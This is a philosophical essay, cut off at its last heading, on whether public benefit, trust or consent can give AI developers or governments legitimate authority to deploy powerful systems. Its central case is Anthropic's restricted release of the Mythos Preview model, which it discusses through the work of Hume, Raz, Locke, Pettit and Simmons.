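# Public trust and public benefit as grounds of legitimate authority to deploy advanced AI

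## What a right to deploy an AI system is

Deploying an AI system means putting it to use outside its development, whether by releasing it to the public, giving it to selected customers, running it inside the company that built it, or using it in government. Most deployments raise only the ordinary questions about selling or using a product. But some affect many people who never chose the system, and philosophers, lawyers and officials disagree about what could entitle a company or government to go ahead in those cases. Some point to the system's benefit to the public, and others to the public's trust in whoever deploys it. Still others hold that the people affected must consent, either individually or collectively through democratic procedures.

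In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The model was a frontier system, meaning one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. It could find unnoticed flaws in software and write code to exploit them. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, it turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship. Such a model could help a hospital's engineers repair its systems or help a criminal gang break into them. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to its *Project Glasswing*.

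Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* treats Anthropic's choice not to sell the model to everyone as reasonable, but finds the arrangement behind it alarming because the next company might choose differently. Schneier on Security makes the related complaint that Anthropic will miss things, and then "the cost will be borne by people who never had a say." Approving of the decision doesn't explain what entitled Anthropic to make it, and the same question would have arisen if the company had sold the model to everyone.

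### Four kinds of permission

A "right to deploy" can mean at least four things, and a company may have one of them without the others.

Legal permission is the simplest form of a right to deploy. A company has it when no law or official order stands in the way, and a government can withdraw it at short notice. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on an executive order of June 2026, stressed that the order authorised no mandatory licence or pre-clearance for releasing AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received an export-control directive at 5:21pm on 12 June and had to switch off two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 was back by 1 July. The Center for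 American Progress, a think tank, calls the resulting American practice a de facto licensing regime. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say that the MONITOR Act, a bill that would require approval before release, would in effect formalise that practice.

Such changes matter morally, since a company normally ought to obey a lawful order. But few people would say that Anthropic's whole moral claim to offer Fable 5 lapsed on 12 June and returned at the end of the month. Whether the company wronged anyone by offering the model is a further question about moral freedom, such as a baker's freedom to sell bread. The baker wrongs nobody by opening a shop and needs no one's permission, but nobody has to buy the bread, and the baker gets no say over anyone else's life.

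Authority is the right to make decisions that bind others or settle matters on their behalf. Power is only the ability to affect people, and Anthropic had plenty of it because it held the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* distinguishes weaker and stronger forms of authority. In the weakest form, an authority is justified in coercing people but they owe it nothing, as may be the case with an occupying army in a just war. A stronger authority can impose duties on people, and the strongest has a right to rule, so people owe their obedience to the authority itself. No AI developer claims that the public must obey it. Anthropic's decision about whose software would get protection first looks more like settling a matter on others' behalf.

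The same entry distinguishes this practical authority from the theoretical authority of an expert, whose judgement gives people reasons to believe something but whose advice they are free to reject. Anthropic's researchers may well have been the best experts on what Mythos could do. Their expertise is a good reason to listen to them about the danger, but it does not alone give them the authority to decide how much danger everyone else should live with.

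A right to deploy also involves permission to impose risk, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm by one's own action. A driver imposes risk on pedestrians without having authority over them, so this permission needs its own justification. Every option Anthropic had with Mythos affected non-users. Selling it widely would have exposed hospital patients to more attacks. Holding it back also shifted risk, because makers of medical-device firmware or regional banking software outside the chosen group got no head start.

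### The ordinary commercial view

Most businesses assume that a company needs no further permission to sell a lawful product. The company is free to make the product, and its customers agree to buy it. A legitimate legislature has already set rules on safety, fraud and liability, and anyone who wants stricter rules can campaign for them. On this view, demanding more of an AI developer would hold it to a standard that nobody applies to car makers or newspapers, whose products also change the lives of people who never bought them.

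Even critics of AI companies accept a good deal of this. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, write about software that makes or helps to make decisions about people, and they assume that powers which a state has already legitimated need no new licence. Insurers setting premiums, lenders setting terms and employers screening applicants may all be covered already, even where software now does the work. The trouble starts, they argue, with new relations of power, where the parties have changed or the kind of power has. Their example is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants for decisions about detention before trial. When judges began to rely on it, the company that made it, Northpointe, acquired an influence over people's liberty that had belonged to the state. (The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich denies that AI creates a new need for legitimation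 in this way.)

The commercial view is harder to defend when a system has broad effects on people who don't use it, because the two things the view relies on, the customer's agreement and the legislature's rules, may both be missing. A customer's agreement doesn't cover other people, such as a patient whose hospital loses its records to an attacker. Just Security observed in the spring of 2026 that the Californian and New York laws on frontier systems require developers to disclose capabilities but give regulators no power to halt a deployment, and that the European Union's AI Act obliges developers to reduce systemic risks without specifying by how much. A company that complies with rules like these still chooses the level of risk itself. If a capability did not exist when the legislature last met, the absence of a rule about it is hard to interpret as permission.

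The company also cannot always reply that its effect on any one outsider is tiny. Lazar (2024) measures power in *Automatic Authorities* by how strongly it affects a person, how much of that person's life it reaches, and how many people a single decision-maker holds it over. Someone who can shift each voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent has little power over any one voter but may still decide an evenly split election.

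Wide effects on outsiders are not enough to refute the commercial view, though. A hit film changes what millions of people who never see it talk about, and its studio needs no mandate to release it. The view is weakest where the possible harm is serious, outsiders cannot avoid it and no law addresses it. The view's defenders can answer that the law should be improved, and Anthropic partly agrees. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process, but objected that the directive was not such a process. Defenders who give this answer concede that lawfulness is enough only once the law is adequate, and they leave open what a company may do until then.

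### Legitimacy, trust and benefit

Writers use the word "legitimacy" to mean either that a company has the right to decide or that people think it does. Power has normative legitimacy when its holder has a right to it, whatever anyone believes, and descriptive legitimacy when the people under it believe the holder has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive usage to the sociologist Max Weber. A president who secretly rigged an election may have descriptive legitimacy without normative legitimacy, while a mayor who won fairly has normative legitimacy but lacks descriptive legitimacy if the town is convinced that the count was crooked.

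Writing about AI often confuses the descriptive and normative senses of legitimacy. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that usefulness is not authorisation. Social media companies gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules. Abiri uses the descriptive sense, so this is a claim about what people accept. Stone and Mittelstadt use the normative sense, and complain that research on acceptance is too often treated as an answer to whether the power is rightful. Abiri takes the definition from the political theorist David Beetham, but Beetham's own formula, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, falls between the two senses. It holds that a power relationship is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", not because people believe it to be legitimate. On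 that account, people can be wrong about whether a company's power meets their own standards.

Trust is an attitude of relying on someone to act well in a matter where they could let you down. Someone is trustworthy if they are competent, honest and reliable in that matter, whether or not anyone trusts them. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that people regarded Volkswagen and Enron as upstanding companies until their misconduct came to light. A careful laboratory that nobody has heard of is trustworthy but not trusted. Trusting someone also differs from believing they have authority. I may trust a surgeon's skill completely and still deny that the surgeon may operate on me without asking.

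Public benefit is the net gain to the people affected, after harms and risks, with attention to who receives it. Expected benefit is what a decision-maker can reasonably forecast, weighting each possible outcome by its probability, and actual benefit is what then results. Suppose a release has a 99 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 1 per cent chance of doing 500 units of harm. The expected benefit is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9 units, so the release looks worthwhile, but the actual result will be either a gain of 10 units or a loss of 500. A good result does not prove that the decision to release was a good one, and the calculation does not show whether the people who would gain are the same people who would be harmed.

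With Mythos, the expected benefit in April was that defenders would fix their software before attackers obtained a similar model. Outsiders had trouble checking even that forecast. Schneier on Security noted that Anthropic had published striking successes but not the model's false-alarm rate, so outsiders could not tell how representative the successes were.

### Who holds power, how, and for what

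Lazar asks three things about any use of power: what it is for, how its holder uses it, and who the holder is. The "what" standard demands justified ends. The "how" standard demands proper procedure, which includes treating like cases alike, giving reasons, and allowing people to contest a decision. The "who" standard demands that the person deciding has the authority to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt adopt the same scheme but keep the word "legitimacy" for the question of who. (Lazar speaks of "procedural legitimacy" for the how and "proper authority" for the who, so the two texts need reading with care.)

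In the Mythos case, the aim was to protect software that billions of people depend on. The procedural questions are whether Anthropic picked its partners by a rule it could state, and whether a maker of hospital equipment that was left out could ask why. The remaining question is why the choice was Anthropic's to make rather than a public body's.

Lazar argues that it matters who decides even when the ends are good and the procedure is fair, because power over others raises objections from individual freedom, social equality and people's claim to govern themselves together. Good results can outweigh these objections without answering them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, contact-tracing apps worked properly on phones only with a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google had designed. The companies chose a version that protected privacy but could not feed into health officials' manual tracing.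 Lazar leaves aside whether they weighed privacy against public health correctly. He argues that even if they did, the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a successful investor whose friend spends impulsively and likes long shots. The investor would manage the friend's finances better than the friend does, but is still not entitled to take them over. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that good ends can sometimes excuse the use of power by someone with no right to it. For example, the apartheid government of South Africa was illegitimate, and although it could permissibly enforce the law against murder, doing so did not make it legitimate.

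Public benefit explains what power is for, but people disagree about whether it can also settle who may hold power. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that in a way it could. On his service conception, an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on reasons they already have, so serving people well is part of what makes it legitimate. Lazar, Stone and Mittelstadt think something is still missing.

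The example of the friend does not settle the matter for AI. It is persuasive largely because the money already belongs to someone, whose decision you would be usurping. Nobody owned the Mythos decision in that way, but somebody had to make it, and no public body had the task. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) discusses the document in which Anthropic sets out principles for its Claude models, and considers the similar defence that someone has to decide and Anthropic at least decides thoughtfully. It answers that "Seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy". That seems right about any lasting right to decide, but necessity may still justify a company in deciding temporarily, much as it justifies a bystander in directing traffic after a crash. The bystander gains no lasting authority by doing it well and has to stop when the police arrive.

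### What argument and evidence can each contribute

Whether benefit can confer authority is a matter for philosophical argument. A poll in which nine in ten people said it can would show only what people believe. Finding out whether Mythos made any hospital safer requires counting fixed flaws and successful attacks, because argument alone cannot establish it. These counts are direct evidence of actual benefit and indirect evidence for the next forecast, but they do not determine how much one group's gain should count against another group's loss.

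Surveys measure trust and descriptive legitimacy at the time they are taken. Experiments can also test what affects them by changing one thing at a time, such as whether people receive reasons for a decision that goes against them. Abiri cites research on procedural justice which found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authorities explain them clearly. This finding is about acceptance, and a plausible false explanation might work just as well as a true one. Case records can show who made a decision, what they knew at the time, and who could have stopped them, which surveys and experiments leave out. They are much weaker evidence of what a different decision would have led to, because nobody can observe what would have happened if, for example, Mythos had been on general sale in April 2026.

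## Arguments that public benefit confers authority

Philosophers developed the argument from benefit with governments in mind. David Hume gave a blunt version in his eighteenth-century essay *Of the Original Contract*. People have to obey their government, Hume wrote, "because society could not otherwise subsist". His opponents traced the duty to a promise, open or tacit, but Hume doubted that most people had ever made one. He also thought the appeal to a promise was unnecessary. In his view, people should keep promises because commerce and cooperation would collapse if they didn't, and the same kind of reason already explains why they should obey magistrates.

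On this view, government is useful because people can't reliably see their long-term interest in justice and hold to it against present temptations. If everyone could, Hume wrote in *Of Political Society*, there would never have been any government. Magistrates supply the needed restraint, but they can lose their authority by failing to serve the people under them. In *Of the measures of allegiance*, Hume agreed with the contract theorists that an egregious tyranny frees its subjects from allegiance. UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* explain that he could reach this conclusion without a contract because people submit to government for security and protection.

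Hume's argument supports having some government but, as he recognized, doesn't establish which one. He called the general obligation to obey very strong, but thought its attachment to a particular prince or form of government "frequently more uncertain and dubious". In doubtful cases he gave considerable weight to whoever already held power, because changes of government bring disorder. A developer that borrows the argument must likewise show why it in particular should have authority. Even if society needs somebody to decide which AI capabilities to release and when, that need supports a regulator at least as well as it supports the company that built the model. Already holding the power also helps the company less than it helped Hume's princes, because transferring a release decision to a public body would be unlikely to cause comparable disorder.

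### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz's service conception is more exact about who has authority, over whom and on what subject. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates the conception's three theses with a yacht club board that bans inflatable slides and other water toys from the marina.

The *dependence thesis* holds that an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. Club members have reason to want a safe and orderly marina, and some have reason to want a slide for their children, so the board should weigh those things. It may also consider matters that no member cares about directly, such as how easily the staff can enforce a rule. But the board would violate the thesis if it banned slides to please a friend who sells rival toys.

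Under the *normal justification thesis*, one party normally has authority over another if the second would probably comply better with their own reasons by treating the first party's directives as binding than by trying to act on those reasons directly. The board has talked to the harbour staff and knows about past accidents, so a member judging alone would probably make more mistakes. "Reasons" here include moral duties as well as personal interests. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fair tax system works out how much people should pay and to whom. They already have reason to contribute a fair share to the common good, but each of them would struggle to work out these details alone.

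According to the *pre-emption thesis*, a legitimate directive replaces some of a person's other reasons, so the person no longer weighs them against it. A member who thinks a slide would be fun can't weigh the fun against the ban, because that was the board's job. Raz compared this to a court's judgment, which the parties can't reopen by repeating their arguments. Reasons outside the board's remit still count, so a member may throw an inflatable to a drowning swimmer.

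It follows that people should sometimes obey a mistaken directive. If members do better overall by following the board's rules, the bad rules bind them along with the good ones. Some critics reply that it can't be rational to ignore the facts of the case at hand. Raz answered that people can make exceptions for clear mistakes without rethinking every case.

### Two limits on the service conception

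According to *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012), a common criticism of the service conception is that it justifies too much. The article finds that Raz did set substantive limits on an authority's jurisdiction, though "reluctantly and equivocally". Two limits appear in his 2006 restatement, *The Problem of Authority*.

Under Raz's *independence condition*, an authority's superior judgement supports its claim to authority only on matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker with a superb record might choose better spouses than most people choose for themselves. Most people would still say that the choice is theirs, and the condition explains why the matchmaker has no authority over it.

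Raz also held that a body has authority only if its subjects can know that it satisfies the other two conditions. Someone who obeys the right authority by luck has no reliable way of finding the right one next time. Subjects don't need to have done the research, but they must be able to find the answer through reasonable inquiry. A developer that keeps its safety evidence secret could therefore lack authority even if its judgement were excellent.

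Placani doubts that people can often know this much. One of her arguments is that passing Raz's test shows only that it makes sense to act *as if* a body were legitimate, not that it is. This seems her weakest argument, because for Raz legitimacy consists mostly in helping people comply with their reasons. Her other two are more troubling for decisions about technology. One is that people may have no common measure for comparing the value of good guidance with the value of deciding for themselves. The other is that the idea of complying with reason may be too vague for anyone to tell whether guidance has helped. It is fairly clear whether a marina has become safer, but much less clear whether a society that gains free translation and loses most of its translators' jobs has complied better with its reasons.

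### What a developer could gain from this test

A developer best meets Raz's test when it sets rules against misuse. Suppose a chemistry teacher asks an AI model how to make a toxic compound and it refuses. The developer may have seen thousands of attempts to extract weapons recipes, and may know which innocent-looking requests can together yield one, while the teacher has seen none of this. The teacher already has reason not to help poisoners, and will probably act on that reason better by accepting the rule than by looking for a way round it. The independence condition is also met, since few people have much at stake in deciding for themselves which toxin recipes to circulate. If outsiders can check the developer's record, the developer seems to have some authority here.

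Now suppose that the same company releases a system that will put many clerks out of work, because it judges that cheaper services are worth the lost jobs. Its experience with misuse doesn't help it make this judgement. Economists can forecast the job losses, but deciding how many are acceptable means weighing some people's job security against other people's savings. Stone and Mittelstadt describe a similar choice on a smaller scale, in which designers of software that predicts reoffending have to trade off the harm of jailing people who would not have reoffended against the harm of releasing people who will. Reasonable people disagree about the right balance, and skill at building the software doesn't resolve the disagreement.

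The independence condition may also rule out the company's claim. It seems that a society should decide for itself how much unemployment or risk to live with, even if a company would decide slightly better. Raz stated the condition for individuals, so applying it to a society takes a further argument. The extension is plausible because these decisions shape the institutions that everyone has to live under, and people have a strong interest in making them together.

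Raz's theory also fits awkwardly because the company changes the labour market without giving the displaced clerk a directive. To apply Raz's test, we would have to treat the release as a decision that the clerk should accept as final, for example by not asking a regulator to stop it. It is hard to see which of the clerk's own reasons would be better served by accepting it.

Any authority that a developer gains in this way is therefore piecemeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on Raz's account, the duty to obey a state likewise covers only some commands and some people, and varies with what each person knows. A hobbyist may have to defer to a developer's rule about a software flaw, while a security researcher who understands the flaw better does not. Raz's account also gives the authority no right to rule.

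### The friend and the despot

Stone and Mittelstadt challenge the normal justification thesis itself with the example of the investor and the impulsive friend. The friend would probably do better with money by obeying the investor, so the thesis appears to give the investor authority over the friend, but almost everyone would say that the investor has none. Stone and Mittelstadt add that being good at finding the fastest supermarket queue doesn't entitle you to choose other people's queues.

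Raz can answer the money case with the independence condition, because running your own finances is part of running your own life. The queue case is harder for him, since hardly anyone values choosing their own queue for its own sake. He could reply that advice would work just as well there, because one shopper can take another's tip without treating it as an order. A tax or a traffic rule, by contrast, works only if most people treat it as binding. This reply makes the queue example a weaker objection to authorities that coordinate large numbers of people. But it does little to support a developer's authority when the developer could publish its findings and let a public body make the rule.

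Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, raises an objection that applies even where coordination is essential. If benefits could make a state legitimate, a dictatorship would be legitimate whenever a well-meaning monarch gave the country just and efficient laws. The republican writers whom Pettit follows thought that absurd. They understood freedom as the absence of domination, and they considered a person dominated if someone else had the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power was used kindly or not at all. A slave with an indulgent master may do as she likes, but only while the master allows it. The seventeenth-century republican Algernon Sidney held that a person who serves "the best and gentlest man in the world" is still a slave.

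Pettit's historical example is the dispute between Britain and its American colonies. In 1766 Parliament repealed the Stamp Act after the colonists complained, but at the same time it passed the Declaratory Act, which asserted its full power to make laws binding them. The colonists had got the change they wanted but were still enraged, because Parliament was claiming to be their master, even if it had chosen to be gentle.

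The views that Pettit rejects on these grounds include one he associates with Raz, that a state is legitimate because it promotes its citizens' aims better than they could themselves. He argues that replacing the benevolent ruler with a virtuous and expert one doesn't help, because virtuous people can become corrupt or have moments of weakness, and power makes corruption more likely. The citizens would still depend on the ruler's continuing goodwill, which is why Pettit requires them to share control of the state equally.

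Pettit is writing about states, which hold a monopoly of power over citizens who can't easily leave. A developer's customers can often go elsewhere, and a legislature can stop the developer. The comparison with a despot fits outsiders better, such as patients whose hospital could suffer an attack that a new model made easier. They can't avoid the effects by cancelling a subscription, and where no law applies they depend on the developer's goodwill. Critics of Anthropic's decision on Mythos made a complaint much like Pettit's when they said that the next company might choose differently.

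### Instrumentalist replies

Instrumentalists hold that authority depends on what it achieves, and some accept that a benevolent despot could be legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Arneson holds that institutions are legitimate to the extent that they bring society close to an ideal egalitarian distribution. On this view, giving some people more political power than others would not reduce legitimacy if it produced more equality overall. Critics reply that political equality is itself one of the most important kinds of equality, so Arneson is giving up part of what he wants to secure.

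An instrumentalist can also say that people fear despots mainly because their goodwill may not last, and that a proper estimate of benefit already includes this danger. Pettit concedes that his criticism would lose force against rulers who could not lose their virtue, though he dismisses such rulers as a fantasy. This suggests that his argument depends heavily on the benefit being insecure. If so, outside checks that made a developer's good conduct more secure would answer part of the objection, but the developer would then have less unchecked authority to defend.

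Christopher Wellman argues that a state may restrict your liberty because of what it does for other people as well as for you. Without a state people would live in serious danger, and since everyone has a duty to help others in need, each person must help provide a state for everybody else, even if they never asked for one. Wellman's argument depends on the premise that political society is the *only* way out of the danger. A developer whose system could find new medicines may be able to point to patients in equally serious need, but it would also have to show that they can't get the same help from a rival, a public laboratory or a release on a regulator's terms.

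John Simmons, a critic of instrumentalism, doubts that a good cause can ever create a duty to obey one particular organisation. Amnesty International protects human rights, but it can't demand dues from people who never joined, who are free to do good in some other way. Instrumentalists reply that a state differs from a charity because justice requires some system of property and contract but leaves many details open, and the state's law fixes them for everyone in the territory. Someone who ignores the local property rules and sends money to a good cause abroad still treats their neighbours unjustly, so refusing to obey a reasonably just authority can itself be a wrong. An AI developer looks more like Amnesty, because people can usually meet their duties to one another without accepting the developer's decisions.

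Jonathan Quong rejects Raz's version but defends a narrower form of the general approach, also called functionalism. He argues that a body can gain authority by helping people fulfil their duties of justice, but not by providing other benefits. His version therefore gives nobody authority over the impulsive friend's investments, which are unwise but wrong nobody. A developer could still gain authority through its rules against helping poisoners, but not through the convenience of its products.

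Instrumentalists can also point out that refusing a large benefit wrongs people. If a system would find treatments for thousands of patients, blocking it until everyone affected agrees leaves those patients to suffer, and they never agreed to that either. This is a good reply to anyone who treats delay as morally neutral, but it shows only that somebody ought to secure the benefit. In a famine, for example, hungry people's claim on a merchant's grain is a reason to open the granary but doesn't give the merchant a right to govern the town.

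Public benefit may confer authority in an emergency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter on whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust and the democratic process is failing. A company might meet all three conditions if it rushed out a fix for a flaw in hospital software during an attack that officials were ignoring. A company releasing a new general-purpose model would usually not meet the second, because nobody yet knows what effects the release will have.

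### Benefits that nobody has seen yet

The claim that public benefit confers authority has to rest on expected benefit. Hume thought that "a small degree of experience and observation" was enough to teach people that they need magistrates, but nobody has comparable experience of an AI system before its deployment. If a developer's authority depended on actual benefit, nobody could tell on the day of release whether the developer had authority, and a reckless company that got lucky would have had it. Raz's test already allows for expected benefit, because it depends on whether people would probably do better by following an authority.

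The developer usually makes the forecast of public benefit, holds most of the evidence for it and earns money if it is favourable. Raz requires that subjects be able to know who has authority over them, so a forecast that outsiders can't check confers no authority, even if it is accurate. Placani, following the philosopher Ulrike Heuer, argues that a false belief can explain or excuse an action but doesn't generally justify it. People who defer to a developer because of a misleading safety report have an excuse for deferring, but the developer still has no authority over them.

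A limited release can supply some of the missing experience. If a few hundred hospitals use a diagnostic system for a year, their results help everyone else forecast its effects more accurately. But some effects appear only at full scale. A trial in three offices may show how much faster the clerks work, but it won't show what happens to wages when every office in the country adopts the system.

### Gains that hide losses

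A forecast of total benefit can be accurate without showing who bears the losses. Suppose that a translation system saves ten million people £20 a year each and costs 5,000 translators £20,000 a year each. The gains are £200 million and the losses are £100 million, which leaves a net gain of £100 million a year. Jeremy Bentham, who judged laws by their contribution to the happiness of citizens, would have had a reason to approve. John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron object that utilitarian reasoning of this kind will convince only the people who stand to gain, and gives those who lose no reason to accept it. Wellman's argument doesn't justify imposing these losses on the translators either, since saving people £20 doesn't rescue them from danger.

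Raz's test avoids the problem of the total because it applies to each person separately. A translator, like a taxpayer, may have moral reasons to accept some loss for others. But a taxpayer's reason is to contribute a *fair* share, and losing most of one's income so that strangers can each save £20 doesn't look like a fair share. It would look fairer if the people who gained compensated the translators for their losses, which would take half of the £200 million. The developer could pay some of that from its own revenue, but only a government could make the ten million people who gained contribute.

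## Arguments that authority requires consent

Translators who lose their income to an AI system could object both to the size of the loss and to not having been asked. Compensation would answer only the first objection. Consent is a voluntary and informed act by which a person gives another a permission or right that the other lacked, as when a householder lets a stranger in. Consent theorists hold that political authority requires such consent from the people subject to it.

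### Locke's argument from equality

John Locke gave the argument its classic form in the seventeenth century, in his *Second Treatise of Government*. He began with people living without any government. In *Excerpts from John Locke's Second Treatise of Government*, he held that nobody in that condition has more power or jurisdiction than anyone else, and that people may act within the law of nature "without asking leave". Since nobody starts out with political power over another adult, Locke thought someone could gain it over me only through my own agreement. On this view, a ruler's wisdom or usefulness may be a good reason for me to agree, but it can't replace my agreement.

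Locke held that people agree once to form a community, and from then on the majority decides for all of them. He thought unanimous consent to each decision was "next to impossible ever to be had", because illness and business keep people away from assemblies and those who do come have different opinions and interests. He also thought a government's power was limited even with consent, because people entrust power to their rulers only for their own good.

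Locke distinguished express consent from tacit consent. Express consent is an explicit promise or declaration that makes someone a permanent member of the society. Tacit consent is shown by conduct, and Locke counted a very wide range of conduct, including owning land, renting a room for a week, or "barely travelling freely on the highway". But tacit consent obliges people to obey the law only while they enjoy these things. A landowner who sells the land is free to join another country, and a foreigner who lives quietly in a country for a lifetime does not become a member of its society by doing so.

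Locke's account of how communities form is especially relevant to AI. He wrote that any number of people may form a community by agreement "because it injures not the freedom of the rest". So people can agree among themselves without asking outsiders, as long as the agreement leaves the outsiders as free as before. Locke also denied that a father's promise could bind his children.

### Hume's ship and Simmons's conclusion

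Hume based his theory on the usefulness of government, but he called the people's consent the best and most sacred foundation a government could have. He argued that governments hardly ever have it, and that almost all of them began in conquest or usurpation. Even in the English Revolution of 1688, the majority of an assembly of seven hundred settled the succession for nearly ten million people.

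Hume argued that people do not tacitly consent to a government merely by staying in its country. A poor artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages has no free choice to leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off. Staying on board does not show that the man freely accepts the captain as his master. Hume added that staying can express consent only if people believe their allegiance is a matter of choice, and most people believe their birth has already settled it. He thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws.

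John Simmons accepts Locke's principle and agrees with Hume that people have rarely consented. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* lists his five conditions for tacit consent. The person must know that the situation calls for consent, have a reasonable period in which to object and know how to do so, and know when that period ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy and must not have extremely harmful consequences for them. Silence can meet these conditions when a committee's chair proposes moving the next meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections. Continuing to live in one's own country doesn't meet them, because nobody has asked for consent and the only way to object is to emigrate. In *Review of A. John Simmons, On the Edge of Anarchy*, Morris (1995) says that Simmons's principles suggest that most contemporary states lack moral legitimacy and that few citizens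 have genuine political obligations.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons thinks a state is justified if having one is morally better than having none, but that it has a right to a particular person's obedience only if that person has actually consented. People who never consented still have the moral duties they owe everyone, such as the duty not to assault their neighbours. Even if hardly any government has the consent it needs, that gives an AI company no authority of its own, though a developer might argue that nobody can blame a company for lacking consent that governments also lack.

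### Signing up and logging on

The nearest thing to express consent in AI is accepting a company's terms of service. Suppose a customer compares three chatbots, reads their terms and signs up for one. She is in much the same position as Hume's foreigner, and her consent does allow the company to do certain things, such as close her account if she breaks its rules. But her consent covers only her own dealings with the company. She hasn't agreed that it may decide how many clerks lose their jobs, any more than someone who opens a bank account has agreed that the bank may set the country's taxes.

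Most users don't read the terms, so a company may have to rely on tacit consent. Raz's account of consent makes this difficult. According to *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, Raz held that people consent only if they act in the belief that doing so will change what someone else may or must do. They must also believe that it will have this effect because they act with that belief, and that observers will understand this. His example was a park with a notice that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. People usually go in to enjoy themselves, without meaning to take on an obligation. Likewise, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe usually just wants a recipe. The rules of the park or the chatbot may still be fair, but for reasons other than consent.

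In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Davis (2017) is more generous to Locke and treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, one that contrary evidence can overturn. On this view, a company could presume that its users accept its ordinary terms until they show otherwise. That seems fair for a rule against sharing passwords, but much less so for an unusual term that few users would expect.

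Even a deliberate click may not be valid consent, because consent has to be informed and voluntary. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that consent to automated decision systems is often neither. Companies keep their software secret, and people often don't know when it is making decisions about them, so they can't consent to it. Even if a company discloses the system, most people may find it too complex to understand. To give informed consent, they would also need to know what data it was trained on, how an organisation uses it and what results they can expect. Better disclosure would help, but Stone and Mittelstadt expect that some people will never understand the technology well enough to give meaningful consent.

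This argument may set too high a standard for consent. Patients can validly consent to a general anaesthetic without knowing how it works if they know the main risks and alternatives. Volunteers in an early drug trial can consent to unknown risks if the researchers tell them the risks are unknown. Users could accept the uncertainties of a new AI model in the same way. Opacity is a more serious obstacle to consent when a company hides what it knows than when nobody fully understands the system.

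The lack of reasonable alternatives is harder to fix. Stone and Mittelstadt describe three ways it can arise. A defendant can't choose a different court to avoid a risk-assessment tool. If every provider in a sector uses automated decisions, changing provider only exchanges one system for another. And a public school without algorithmic admissions may exist but be too far away. Poor and marginalised people have the fewest alternatives, so their consent is the least likely to be voluntary. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimate low-stakes systems that people can reasonably go without. These might include a film recommender but would not include software that decides who gets a mortgage.

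### Does mass use amount to consent?

A developer with many millions of users could argue that their continued use is a kind of public consent, because nobody forced them to sign up, they can leave whenever they like, and they keep coming back.

For users, the argument is partly right. Each gives the company some permission, subject to the doubts about information and alternatives. But these permissions don't add up to a larger one. A million people who let a barber cut their hair haven't given the barber authority over anyone else's hair. Some users also have little choice, for example because their employer requires the product. Hume observed that people often accept a ruler because he has held power for a long time, so their acceptance results from his power and can't be its original source. The same may be true of an AI system that an office has come to depend on. Heavy use is therefore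 better evidence that people find a product useful than that they have authorised the company to make decisions for society.

Non-users have done nothing that could count as giving permission, and users can't give it for them. If all the other neighbours agree to a bonfire, they accept the smoke for themselves but not for the man with asthma next door. Locke's defence of private agreements, that they leave everyone else as they were, also fails here because the smoke affects the man. The release of a hacking model likewise affects a hospital's patients, however many customers are happy with it.

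However, not every effect on outsiders requires their consent. Candle makers had no right to veto electric light, and the translators who lose work to a better competitor may have no such right either. The patients have a stronger complaint because a cyberattack threatens their safety and their private records, and people have a much stronger claim to safety and privacy than to continued demand for their services.

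Non-users' silence is weak evidence that they consent to a developer's decision unless they know about it and have some means of objecting. *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy* (Cíbik 2022) proposes to define tacit consent as the absence of active dissent, instead of inferring it from residence. If this definition applied to companies as well as states, a developer could claim the consent of everyone who had not protested. That would include patients at hospitals outside the group Anthropic chose for early access to Mythos, even though they had no chance to object beforehand.

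Living in a society that uses AI is even weaker evidence of consent. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, point out that Locke's tacit consent requires that people have a real option to leave. They don't have that option if they can't take part in society without automated tax filing, digital identity checks or algorithmic welfare decisions. Emigration may not help either, because attackers with a capable AI model can reach hospitals in almost any country, whereas Hume's artisan would have escaped his king by moving abroad.

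Where people can't opt out, Chung and Schiff suggest safeguards that come close to the conditions for consent. For example, citizens might have time to review and challenge new rules in an AI tax system before they take effect. This could well make the system fairer, but a citizen who objects and loses still hasn't consented to it.

### What reasonable people would accept

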